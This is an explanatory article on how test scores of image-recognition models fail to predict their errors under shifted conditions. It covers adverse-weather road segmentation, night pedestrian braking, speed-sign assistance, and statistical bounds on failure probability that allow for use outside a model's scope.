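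D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions heavily degraded by software, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

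| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Accuracy fell in every new condition, by between 15 and 67 percentage points, and the ordinary test score did not show how far it would fall. The networks' scores also varied more. On pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by about ten points, although their ordinary scores were almost the same. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a network's ordinary score and its score on images with any one kind of damage.

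A larger network, trained first on a much bigger collection of images, reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs and was far more accurate on the degraded ones. But the accuracy of 30 copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test images, so the experiment doesn't match the premise exactly. But the argument only needs the copies to have equal scores, because developers publish the score rather than the individual answers. The random seed made little difference on ObjectNet and on images with altered brightness, so how much a test leaves undetermined varies with the condition.

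Medical models showed a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference.

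Other faults appear in every model with a good score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the data, so any model that used them would score better on the test but do worse on unmarked skin. Comparing several trained copies won't reveal a fault they all share. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend *stress tests*, which check specific behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

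### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence that test scores do carry over to new conditions. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often fell close to a straight line:

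Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog, and 98% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of familiar data usually moved it along the line rather than off it.

This does not contradict the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy under familiar conditions varied widely, so a few points of scatter hardly disturbed the line. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all had nearly the same accuracy under familiar conditions, so comparing them shows only the scatter.

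A manufacturer can use the line to choose between two models, since the one with the better test score will probably do better in fog too. But to predict how often the chosen model will be wrong in fog, the manufacturer needs to know a and b. The sign reader's test accuracy is 99.46%, which is 2.55 on the probit scale. If b is 0, the same test score gives an error rate on shifted images of 3.7% when a is 0.7 and about 10% when a is 0.5.

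Finding a and b requires labelled images from the new conditions. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that without such images, the pattern doesn't help estimate a model's accuracy there. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) likewise states that prediction depends on knowing the line's parameters. Developers who have labelled images of snow-covered signs can measure the error rate on them directly.

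Under some shifts, models' accuracy in familiar conditions has no clear linear relationship with their accuracy in new ones. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in images of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The relationship was also weak when random noise was added to small photographs, where a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs.

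They offer a simple mathematical model of when lines appear. In its basic form, the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, and departures from the line shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction instead, the line can disappear. Crossing a national border is a fairly unfavourable case, because it changes the colours and shapes that a sign reader relies on.

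Research since 2024 has weakened the objection further. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features (input properties irrelevant to the task) can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such reversals within benchmarks where the overall trend is upward. The subsets with a reversed trend sometimes made up more than half of the shifted data. MIT EECS's account of the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives an example from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, despite a high average there.

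Salaudeen and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for subsets of examples where the trend fails, so finding some is unsurprising. The size of the subsets is more informative, as is the match between some of them and recognisable groups of patients. For instance, models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The researchers also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a reversal of the trend.

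*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests why the upward trend is so common. A model may rely on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, such as cows standing on grass. The paper derives the conditions under which shifted data expose this reliance, and finds that most leading benchmarks don't meet them. In those benchmarks, the misleading pattern still holds in the shifted data, so accuracy on the original and shifted data rises together. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also worked on this paper, so it is not independent confirmation, but the Camelyon17 results from 2021 also support its explanation.

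### Estimating error without labels

Labelling is often the expensive part of testing, but a car's camera constantly records unlabelled images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for estimating the error rate from such images, called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that, on familiar, labelled data, the share of images scoring below it equals the model's error rate. The share of unlabelled images below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate for those images.

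For the sign reader, developers would choose the threshold so that 0.54% of familiar images fall below it. They would then run the model on unlabelled winter images. If 6% of those fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate in winter is 6%. The method relies only on the share of images below the threshold matching the error rate, so the images below it need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

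The method often works well. The better version's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected or differently styled ImageNet images, and by 2.9 points on a new set of small photographs. The errors were much larger when familiar categories contained unfamiliar subtypes, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Across four datasets like this, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

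Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every shift. Suppose developers know everything about the familiar data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. They can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs only if their assumptions about the shift also fix p(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct answers in the new conditions. With the British "50" sign, for example, the sign reader's confidence stays high and its estimated error rate stays low, even if every speed it reports is wrong.

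Under covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays the same, developers can calculate accuracy in the new conditions exactly. They weight each familiar test image by p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how much more common such an image is in the new conditions. In the same way, they could reweight results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is. The calculation is exact only if every kind of new input also occurs in the familiar data. If the test has no snow, p_old(x) is zero for a snow-covered sign, and developers cannot give any test image extra weight to stand in for it.

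Newer comparisons confirm that the methods are useful but unreliable. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the method's ordering of the models and the correct ordering was above 0.7, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of artificially degraded small photographs, but none were effective on two sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

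Average Thresholded Confidence was among the better methods and passed on 19 of the 29 datasets. It failed on Camelyon17, with a correlation of 0.30, and on a set of chest X-rays, with 0.05. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence contributed to some of the failures. In a set of celebrity portraits, models had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently classified blond men as not blond. A method that relies on low confidence to detect errors will miss these mistakes.

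A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A method that estimated every model's error rate at half its true value would still rank the models perfectly. For safety, the size of the error rate matters, so the rank correlations in *ODP-Bench*, if anything, overstate how well the methods work.

### Widening the test

The most practical reply to this argument is to add the missing conditions to the test. The argument still holds, but it no longer applies to those conditions because developers have sampled them.

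Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points of use outside the test are in snow. Developers collect labelled images of snow-covered signs and find an error rate of 12%. The tested conditions now cover 98% of use, and their weighted error rate is

(95% × 0.54% + 3% × 12%) / 98% ≈ 0.89%

The total error is now between 0.87% and 2.87%, instead of between 0.51% and 5.51%. The model is the same, but its published error rate has risen from 0.54% to 0.89% and its worst-case total error has fallen by almost half. A buyer comparing published error rates might well prefer the model with the narrower test.

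The new figure is valid only if the added images represent the snow that drivers meet, including light snow, wet snow and snow at night. Kläs lists several sampling methods for this. One is stratified random sampling, in which developers divide the population into groups, such as types of weather, and draw at random from each. They can then include enough images of a rare group and later weight its results by the group's share of the population.

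Testing every combination of conditions requires many images. If a model makes no errors on n independent images, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 0.54% in one condition therefore takes about 560 independent images with no errors. For 120 combinations of weather, light and road type, the total is about 67,000 images. A car manufacturer could collect that many, but some combinations hardly ever occur, and Hodge and colleagues note that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

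In *ODP-Bench*, methods that worked on artificial damage often failed on natural shifts, which is a reason to be cautious about filling gaps in a test with artificial fog and snow. A model's error rate in artificial snow may be a poor guide to its error rate in real snow until developers have compared the two.

Developers also have to think of a condition before they can add it to the test, and they can't photograph signs that a government has yet to introduce. Widening the test therefore reduces p_out, but not to zero, and the total error still includes error of unknown size from conditions outside the test.

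Even when a test covers more conditions, reporting only the average can hide a high error rate in one of them. In the example, the average error rate is 0.89%, but the model misreads about one in eight signs in snow. The chest X-ray results show the same problem in real data. At the second hospital, a high average score hid groups of patients for whom the best models were the worst choice. Publishing a separate error rate for each condition makes such differences visible and lets a manufacturer in Norway weight the figure for snow differently from one in Spain.

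## Perception systems measured under conditions their usual tests leave out

Researchers have measured error separately for each condition in *semantic segmentation* of road scenes, a common perception task in which a network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, pavement, pedestrian or car. Developers often train and test these networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street images taken mostly by day in clear weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) introduced a second set of images, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, to measure how the networks perform in other conditions.

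They drove around Switzerland for several days, filming in fog, rain and snow and at night, and kept only the stretches where these conditions were intense. From these recordings they chose 4,006 images, about a thousand for each condition, and annotators labelled them with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Each image is paired with one taken at the same place in clear daylight, which helped the annotators label areas they could not make out in the fog or the dark.

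The usual score is *mean intersection over union*. For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assigned to the class, divided by the number that either of them assigned to it. If a model marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 20 pedestrian pixels, its score for pedestrians is 60/100, or 60%. The overall score is the average over the 19 classes. Motorcycles count as much as the road surface, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the pixels are wrong.

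### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

HRNet, one of the best networks of its time, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes. When Sakaridis and colleagues ran the same Cityscapes-trained network on the new images, it scored 35.3% overall and 20.6% at night.

Newer models do better, but their scores still drop a lot. *Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models trained on Cityscapes, first on 500 Cityscapes images and then, unchanged, on 406 ACDC images. Five of them scored between 71% and 79% on Cityscapes and between 46% and 51% on ACDC, and ranked in the same order on both sets, as the accuracy-on-the-line pattern predicts. The sixth, GSS, was third best on Cityscapes with 75.0% and last on ACDC with 37.3%. Someone choosing by Cityscapes score would have preferred it to three models that scored at least nine points higher in bad weather.

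HRNet is a similar exception. It scored highest of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC, but lowest of the four when trained only on Cityscapes, behind the older RefineNet, which scored 43.7%. The researchers suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes.

These research networks have no written scope, so whether fog, rain, snow and night are in scope depends on the car using the network. The intended scope of a car meant for all driving conditions would include them, although the Cityscapes test does not. If the car were limited to clear daylight, these conditions would be out of scope, and the low scores would be a reason to enforce the limit.

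### How much of the loss comes from poor images

To estimate how much of the loss comes from input quality and how much from missing training examples, one can train the same network on the difficult conditions and measure how much of the loss disappears.

After training on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0% on it, recovering 39.7 of the 45.1 points it had lost. The remaining 5.4 points, about 12% of the loss, are a rough estimate of the loss caused by poor images, because the training also adapted the network to a different camera and to Swiss streets. At night the remainder was larger, at 15.1 of 59.8 points, or a quarter.

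Training on bad weather didn't make HRNet worse in good weather. After training on both Cityscapes and ACDC, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. Night images seem especially worth collecting. DeepLabv3+ scored 58.5% in fog after training only on night images, but 40.7% at night after training only on fog images.

A more recent model held up well in three of the four conditions without any such training. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a Bosch study, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) started with REIN, a segmentation model built on a large network pretrained on a much broader collection of images. They trained it on Cityscapes and then on the clear-weather counterparts of the ACDC images. It scored 78.6% in clear weather.

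| Model and training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes only | 38.4% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 20.6% |
| HRNet, all four ACDC conditions | 74.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| REIN, clear images only | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| REIN, clear images and all four conditions | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

The two models' scores come from different parts of ACDC, so small differences between them mean little. REIN also did better in fog than in clear weather, which is odd but may only mean that the foggy streets were simpler scenes. But the gap between REIN and HRNet is far too large to be explained by differences in the images. Some of it comes from REIN's second round of training, on clear Swiss images, which left weather and light as the main differences between its training and test images. The original training of the large network inside REIN may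 also have included fog and snow, in which case these conditions were missing only from the driving data.

REIN scored 20.8 points lower at night than in clear weather, and training on real night images recovered only 4.3 of those points. Missing examples therefore accounted for only about a fifth of REIN's loss at night, compared with three quarters of HRNet's. Both models still had a similar loss after training, about 15 to 17 points, probably because dark images lack detail. A better camera or headlights might improve REIN's results at night more than additional labelled images would.

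Shapiro and colleagues also tried turning clear photographs into foggy, rainy, snowy and night scenes. These artificial images raised the night score to 60.5%, a gain more than half as large as that from real night images. Simple edits, such as changing the brightness and colours, did about as well, at 60.6%. The artificial images made almost no difference in fog and rain.

Night is still the hardest condition in the latest results, from *LiDSeg* (2026), published in November. The paper describes an efficient network that scores 75.07% after training with ACDC labels, almost exactly HRNet's score from 2021.

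### Whether confidence fell with accuracy

A car can allow for a drop in accuracy if the model's confidence drops too. Cai and colleagues measured how closely confidence matched accuracy using the *expected calibration error*. They grouped pixels by the model's confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share the model got right, and averaged the gaps. If a model is 90% confident about a group of pixels and right about 80% of them, the gap is 10 percentage points.

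For five models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points on Cityscapes and 8.5 to 12.6 points on ACDC. The measure doesn't show whether a model was too confident or not confident enough, but because accuracy fell so much, the most likely explanation is that confidence didn't fall as far.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) found that moving from Cityscapes to ACDC roughly tripled the segmentation error of older networks and doubled that of newer ones, but multiplied the calibration error of all of them by about 40. The newer networks were more robust but not noticeably better calibrated. Rescaling a model's confidence, a standard correction, reduced the calibration error, but it remained much larger on ACDC than on Cityscapes. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that averaging several models isn't a dependable remedy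 either, based on tests with artificially damaged Cityscapes images.

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it is lower where the model is wrong. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen wrong pixel has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. For Mask2Former, one of the models that Cai and colleagues tested, the figure was 95% on Cityscapes and 90% on ACDC. For DDP, it fell from 94% to 71%. DDP had the highest segmentation score of all the models on both datasets, but its confidence was the least informative in ACDC's bad weather.

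Training on the difficult conditions may not solve this. Sakaridis and colleagues scored networks trained on ACDC with a measure that rewards low confidence in areas people cannot make out and penalises it elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its own confidence values and 70.0% when the researchers set its confidence to 100% everywhere. It would have scored 73.3% if its confidence had been low in exactly the areas people cannot make out.

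### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tests automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The dummies in its standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Before 2024, IIHS rated night performance separately. In those ratings, the Subaru Forester earned "superior", the top rating, and the Honda CR-V earned "advanced", according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). IIHS had not rated the Mazda CX-5 at night.

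In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested 2023 models of all three cars with different pedestrian clothing and street lighting. They drove each car at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on roadworkers' clothing. It crossed from either side, with no street lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US government recommends. The table shows how much the cars slowed with their low beams on, where 100% means they stopped in time.

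| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda 88% and the Subaru 2%. These totals include runs with the dummy in plain black on an unlit road, where the Honda didn't slow at all, so they don't isolate the effect of the clothing. That effect is clearest at 20 lux, where the Mazda slowed by 84% before reaching the dummy in black but didn't slow at all before reaching the same dummy with reflective strips.

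Kidd and Spivey made at most three runs in each condition and reported no statistical tests. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with the strips, under any lighting and from either side, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Poor light explains some of the failures. On an unlit road, the Honda's slowing for a dummy in black rose from 0% to 40% with high beams, and the Mazda's rose from 30% to 68%. Poor light doesn't explain the failures with reflective strips, which send more light back to the car. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. Overexposure, which washed out the yellow diamond in the German sign benchmark, might also play a part. The Subaru stopped in all but one run, so the task is feasible with equipment already on sale.

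Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025) reports that Honda described the experiment as "non-standard" testing. The test was non-standard, but such a system is meant to detect people on a crosswalk at night, and people wear reflective clothing to be seen there. The condition therefore seems to fall within the system's intended scope, although the usual tests omit it. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standardised dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly.

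Outside testers can't measure these systems' confidence, because a car that fails to brake looks the same whether its software detected nothing or detected something with too little confidence to trigger braking.

The strips in the experiment were on black cloth, while real roadworkers wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American motoring association AAA later tested four sedans from 2024 and 2025 using a dummy in real high-visibility clothing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with the dummy in this clothing, AAA (2025) reports. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. So the problem can also occur with real high-visibility clothing, though not in every car. Overall, the share of collisions avoided at night rose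 from zero in AAA's 2019 tests to 60% in 2025.

Crash records also show the gap between day and night. IIHS found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### Signs from a region missing from the training data

Traffic-sign classifiers have done better than road-scene models when researchers tested them in an unfamiliar place. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* gathered more than a million images of 454 kinds of sign from around the world. In its ordinary test, where training and test images come from the same regions, ResNet-50 classified 92.6% of signs correctly, and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classified 95.3% correctly.

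The researchers then trained each model again without images from one region and tested it on signs from that region. They did this for nine countries, and also held out one worldwide dataset. Averaged over all ten tests, ResNet-50 scored 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%, and none of the 19 models averaged below 87%. On American signs, with American images left out of training, ResNet-50 scored 90.7% and CLIP 95.5%.

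When German images were removed from its training data, ResNet-50 misread 5.1% of the signs in the German benchmark. The network that Cireşan and colleagues trained on German signs misread 0.54%, about a ninth as many. The missing German images account for only part of this difference, because the two networks also differ in design and ResNet-50 had to choose among 454 kinds of sign instead of 43.

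The result also doesn't show that a sign reader trained in one country will work in another, because these models had learned from many other countries, including ones with similar signs. A manufacturer who intends a model for worldwide use would regard the held-out region as within scope but missing from the training data. For the German sign reader, the United States is outside the scope. The test also doesn't clearly cover mistakes like the one with the British "50", because the researchers kept signs with different numbers apart but don't list units among the differences they preserved.

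Poor image quality can lower accuracy more than an unfamiliar region does. On signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, ResNet-50 scored 87.7%, slightly below its average for held-out regions. Poland was the hardest country for many of the models, and ResNet-50 scored 84.6% there. Poor images can't be the main reason, since CLIP scored 97.2% on the same signs. The benchmark scores only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether their confidence fell on unfamiliar signs.

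### Speed limits on ordinary roads

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the current speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. To gain approval, a system must show the correct limit for 90% of the distance on a drive of about 250 miles, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports on three cars that Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, tested on real roads. The worst car showed the correct speed limit for 91.3% of the distance driven, and the best for 98.39%. Thatcham also measured how often the cars showed the correct limit at the points where the limit changed. On that measure, the worst car scored 74.3% and the best 90.3%.

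An example shows how the two scores can differ so much. Suppose a car passes ten speed limit changes in 100 miles and, after three of them, shows the wrong limit for three miles each time. The displayed limit is right for 91% of the distance but at only 70% of the changes. Long stretches with a constant limit dominate the distance score, although the driver needs the information most when the limit changes.

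The roads in this test were within the intended scope, and the approval test also includes changes in speed limit, but gives them little weight. In a draft, Euro NCAP (2024), the European car-safety rating programme, proposed awarding points for accuracy both by distance and at changes in limit, with a threshold of 80% for each. On Thatcham's figures, the worst car would meet the threshold for distance but not the one for changes.

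The results don't show how many of the errors began with a misread sign. Speed assistance can combine the camera with satellite navigation and stored maps, so an outdated map can produce the same wrong display as a blurred image. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its owner's manual, lists causes including glare, weak headlights, sudden changes of brightness at tunnels, signs on a neighbouring road and crossing a national border. Crossing a border can take the system outside the conditions it was designed for, while glare and weak headlights reduce the quality of its input.

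All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham did not measure the systems' internal confidence, but whatever its level, it did not prevent the display of these readings. If the cruise control follows the displayed limit, such an error can cause sudden braking or acceleration. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends that manufacturers filter out any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country where the car is sold. This filter is the kind of checkable rule around a model that Kläs and Vollmer had in mind, and it needs no estimate of confidence. It would still let through a recognised limit that is wrong for the road, such as 50 mph where the limit is 30.

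## Adding the chance of leaving the scope to a failure probability

Road tests such as Thatcham's count errors in finished cars, but manufacturers also have to judge before release whether a component will fail rarely enough. Much of their evidence then is a test score. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to correct such a score for the chance that the car leaves the component's scope. Its example is a component that detects stop signs in camera images and whose scope is public streets in Germany.

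The car could cross a junction without stopping if the model misses a stop sign and the component gives no warning that the answer may be wrong. If there is a warning, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler back-up or ask the driver to take over. Kläs and colleagues therefore limit only misses that come without a warning. For an image that shows a stop sign, the probability of such a miss must be at most 0.002, and the manufacturer must be 99.99% confident that it is.

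The figure of 0.002 is only an illustration. In a real project, engineers would start from the risk allowed for the whole vehicle and divide it among the vehicle's parts. They might require the vehicle to cause less harm than human drivers do. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives the accident rate of an average German driver as about one in 100,000 hours. Missing one image in 500 can be compatible with such a low rate, because the car takes more images of the same sign, a map may also show the sign, and often nobody is coming the other way.

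A trained model normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from which images the car's camera takes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore defines a model's failure probability as the total frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong.

### A car that never leaves the scope

Suppose first that p_out is 0. The developers test the model on 100,000 images of stop signs that represent German streets and have no labelling errors. They don't need images without stop signs, because the model can't miss a sign that isn't there. (The calculation therefore ignores false alarms. A model that reported a stop sign in every image would pass.)

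With 200 misses, the measured rate would be exactly 0.002, but a model with a higher true rate could produce 200 misses by chance. The margin of error can be wide in a small sample. In an example from NIST, the American standards institute, 4 of 20 items are defective, and the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 40%.

To be 99.99% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.002, the developers need so few misses that a model with a true rate of 0.002 would do as well at most once in 10,000 tests. Such a model misses 200 of 100,000 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the limit is about 3.7 standard deviations below the average. Kläs and colleagues give the condition as fewer than 149 misses. Statisticians call this kind of limit a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Scholz (2007) describes it as exact in the sense that its probability of covering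 the true rate never falls below the stated confidence.

The bound assumes that the images are independent. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) lists this among the assumptions behind such calculations, along with a test set that represents actual use. If the developers took thirty images of each sign, as in the German benchmark, 100,000 images would show only about 3,300 signs. In the extreme case, the model gets all thirty images of a sign right or all thirty wrong, so the test has only about 3,300 independent trials. With no misses in n independent trials, the upper limit on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence is about 9.2/n, which here is 0.0028 and not good enough.

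### Adding use outside the scope

The car may sometimes leave the scope, for example when a German car crosses into France or when Germany changes the design of its stop signs. As before, the total error rate is the average of e_in, the error rate inside the scope, and e_out, the error rate outside it, each weighted by its share of use. Here, only missed stop signs count as errors.

Kläs and colleagues set e_out to 1, so every stop sign outside the scope counts as missed. The target then requires that

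e_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out ≤ 0.002

Subtracting p_out from both sides and dividing by (1 − p_out) gives the highest permitted miss rate inside the scope:

e_in ≤ (0.002 − p_out) / (1 − p_out)

If one use in 2,000 is outside the scope, p_out is 0.0005 and the limit is 0.0015 / 0.9995, or about 0.0015. Use outside the scope takes up a quarter of the permitted risk, even if the model misses no signs in Germany. In a test of 100,000 images, the number of misses must stay below about 106 instead of 149.

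If p_out is 0.002, the limit is zero. The model would have to be perfect inside its scope, and no finite test can show that. Even a perfect score on 100,000 images only shows that the miss rate is below about 0.00009, so no result of this test is good enough unless p_out is below about 0.0019.

Conditions inside the scope that the test left out can also push the failure probability above the target. If snow covers 3% of the stop signs that drivers meet and the test images contain no snow, that share is fifteen times the target. Kläs and colleagues deal with this separately, by requiring evidence that the test data represent the scope. This requirement is demanding because, under the worst-case assumption, all the conditions missing from the test, inside or outside the scope, must together make up less than 0.2% of use to meet their target.

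### Warnings during use

Warnings can relax the limit. One kind flags answers inside the scope that may be wrong, and another flags that the car may have left the scope. Let d_in be the share of misses inside the scope that the component flags, and d_out the share of uses outside the scope that it flags. Only unflagged misses count towards the target:

e_in × (1 − p_out) × (1 − d_in) + p_out × (1 − d_out) ≤ 0.002

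The limit on the miss rate inside the scope becomes

e_in ≤ (0.002 − p_out × (1 − d_out)) / ((1 − p_out) × (1 − d_in))

Kläs and colleagues omit a factor of (1 − p_out) when they subtract the flagged misses. This makes their limit slightly too high but doesn't change their rounded results.

In their example, the model misses about 200 of 100,000 test images and the component flags 85 of these misses, or 42.5%. Because 200 is a small sample, they use the lower bound at 99.99% confidence, about 30%. With d_in at 0.30 and d_out at 0, the limit rises to 0.0015 / (0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021.

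A better model makes d_in harder to establish, because it produces fewer misses on which to test the warnings. If the test had produced only 100 misses and the component had flagged the same proportion of them, the developers could claim a d_in of only about 25%. The bounds on the miss rate and on d_in each hold with 99.99% confidence, so both hold together with at least 99.98% confidence.

Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the use outside the scope happens outside Germany and that a check of the car's GPS position catches 99% of that half. This makes d_out 0.495 and leaves an unflagged share of 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025. The limit rises to 0.00175 / (0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0025. They assume no benefit from more advanced detectors, which compare an image with the training data, because they see no sound way to measure how often these work.

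A high d_in can't make up for a high p_out. Once p_out exceeds 0.002, a car that flagged all its misses in Germany would still fail the target. With the GPS check, p_out can rise to almost 0.004 before the limit reaches zero. Further gains have to come from the other half of the cases, such as redesigned signs, which a GPS position doesn't reveal.

The calculation leaves out false warnings. If the component flags correct answers, the car slows down unnecessarily. A component that flagged every image would meet the target but be useless, so manufacturers also need a limit on false warnings.

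### Errors in the labels

People label the test images, and they make mistakes. Suppose an annotator overlooks a stop sign behind a branch and the model overlooks it too. The answer matches the label, so the test counts it as correct. Kläs and colleagues don't assume that such coincidences are rare, because images that are hard for people are often hard for models as well. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a miss:

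true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + share of wrong labels

If one label in 1,000 is wrong, developers have to subtract 0.001 from each limit. The table shows the results for a test of 100,000 images, with each row adding to the one above.

| Case | Limit on the miss rate | Misses must stay below | Limit with label errors | Misses must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use outside the scope | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
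| p_out of 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| 30% of misses flagged | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 | about 76 |
| 49.5% of out-of-scope use flagged | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 | about 106 |

An accuracy of 99.9% would be good for most sets of labels, but here the label errors add twice as much to the failure probability as use outside the scope does. They also halve the p_out that the manufacturer can tolerate without warnings, from 0.002 to about 0.001. Developers can estimate the error rate by having several people label the same images independently and measuring how often they disagree. They can then check the doubtful images again.

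### Where an estimate of p_out comes from

Developers can measure the miss rate on test images, but they have much less evidence for estimating p_out. Kläs and colleagues suggest combining data on where a manufacturer's existing cars have been, the images those cars recorded, and how often traffic signs have changed. They concede that statistics alone usually aren't enough and that experts must supply the missing estimates, making them pessimistic enough for the required confidence. Confidence of 99.99% is hard to verify, because it would take tens of thousands of comparable estimates to find out whether an expert's limits hold 9,999 times in 10,000.

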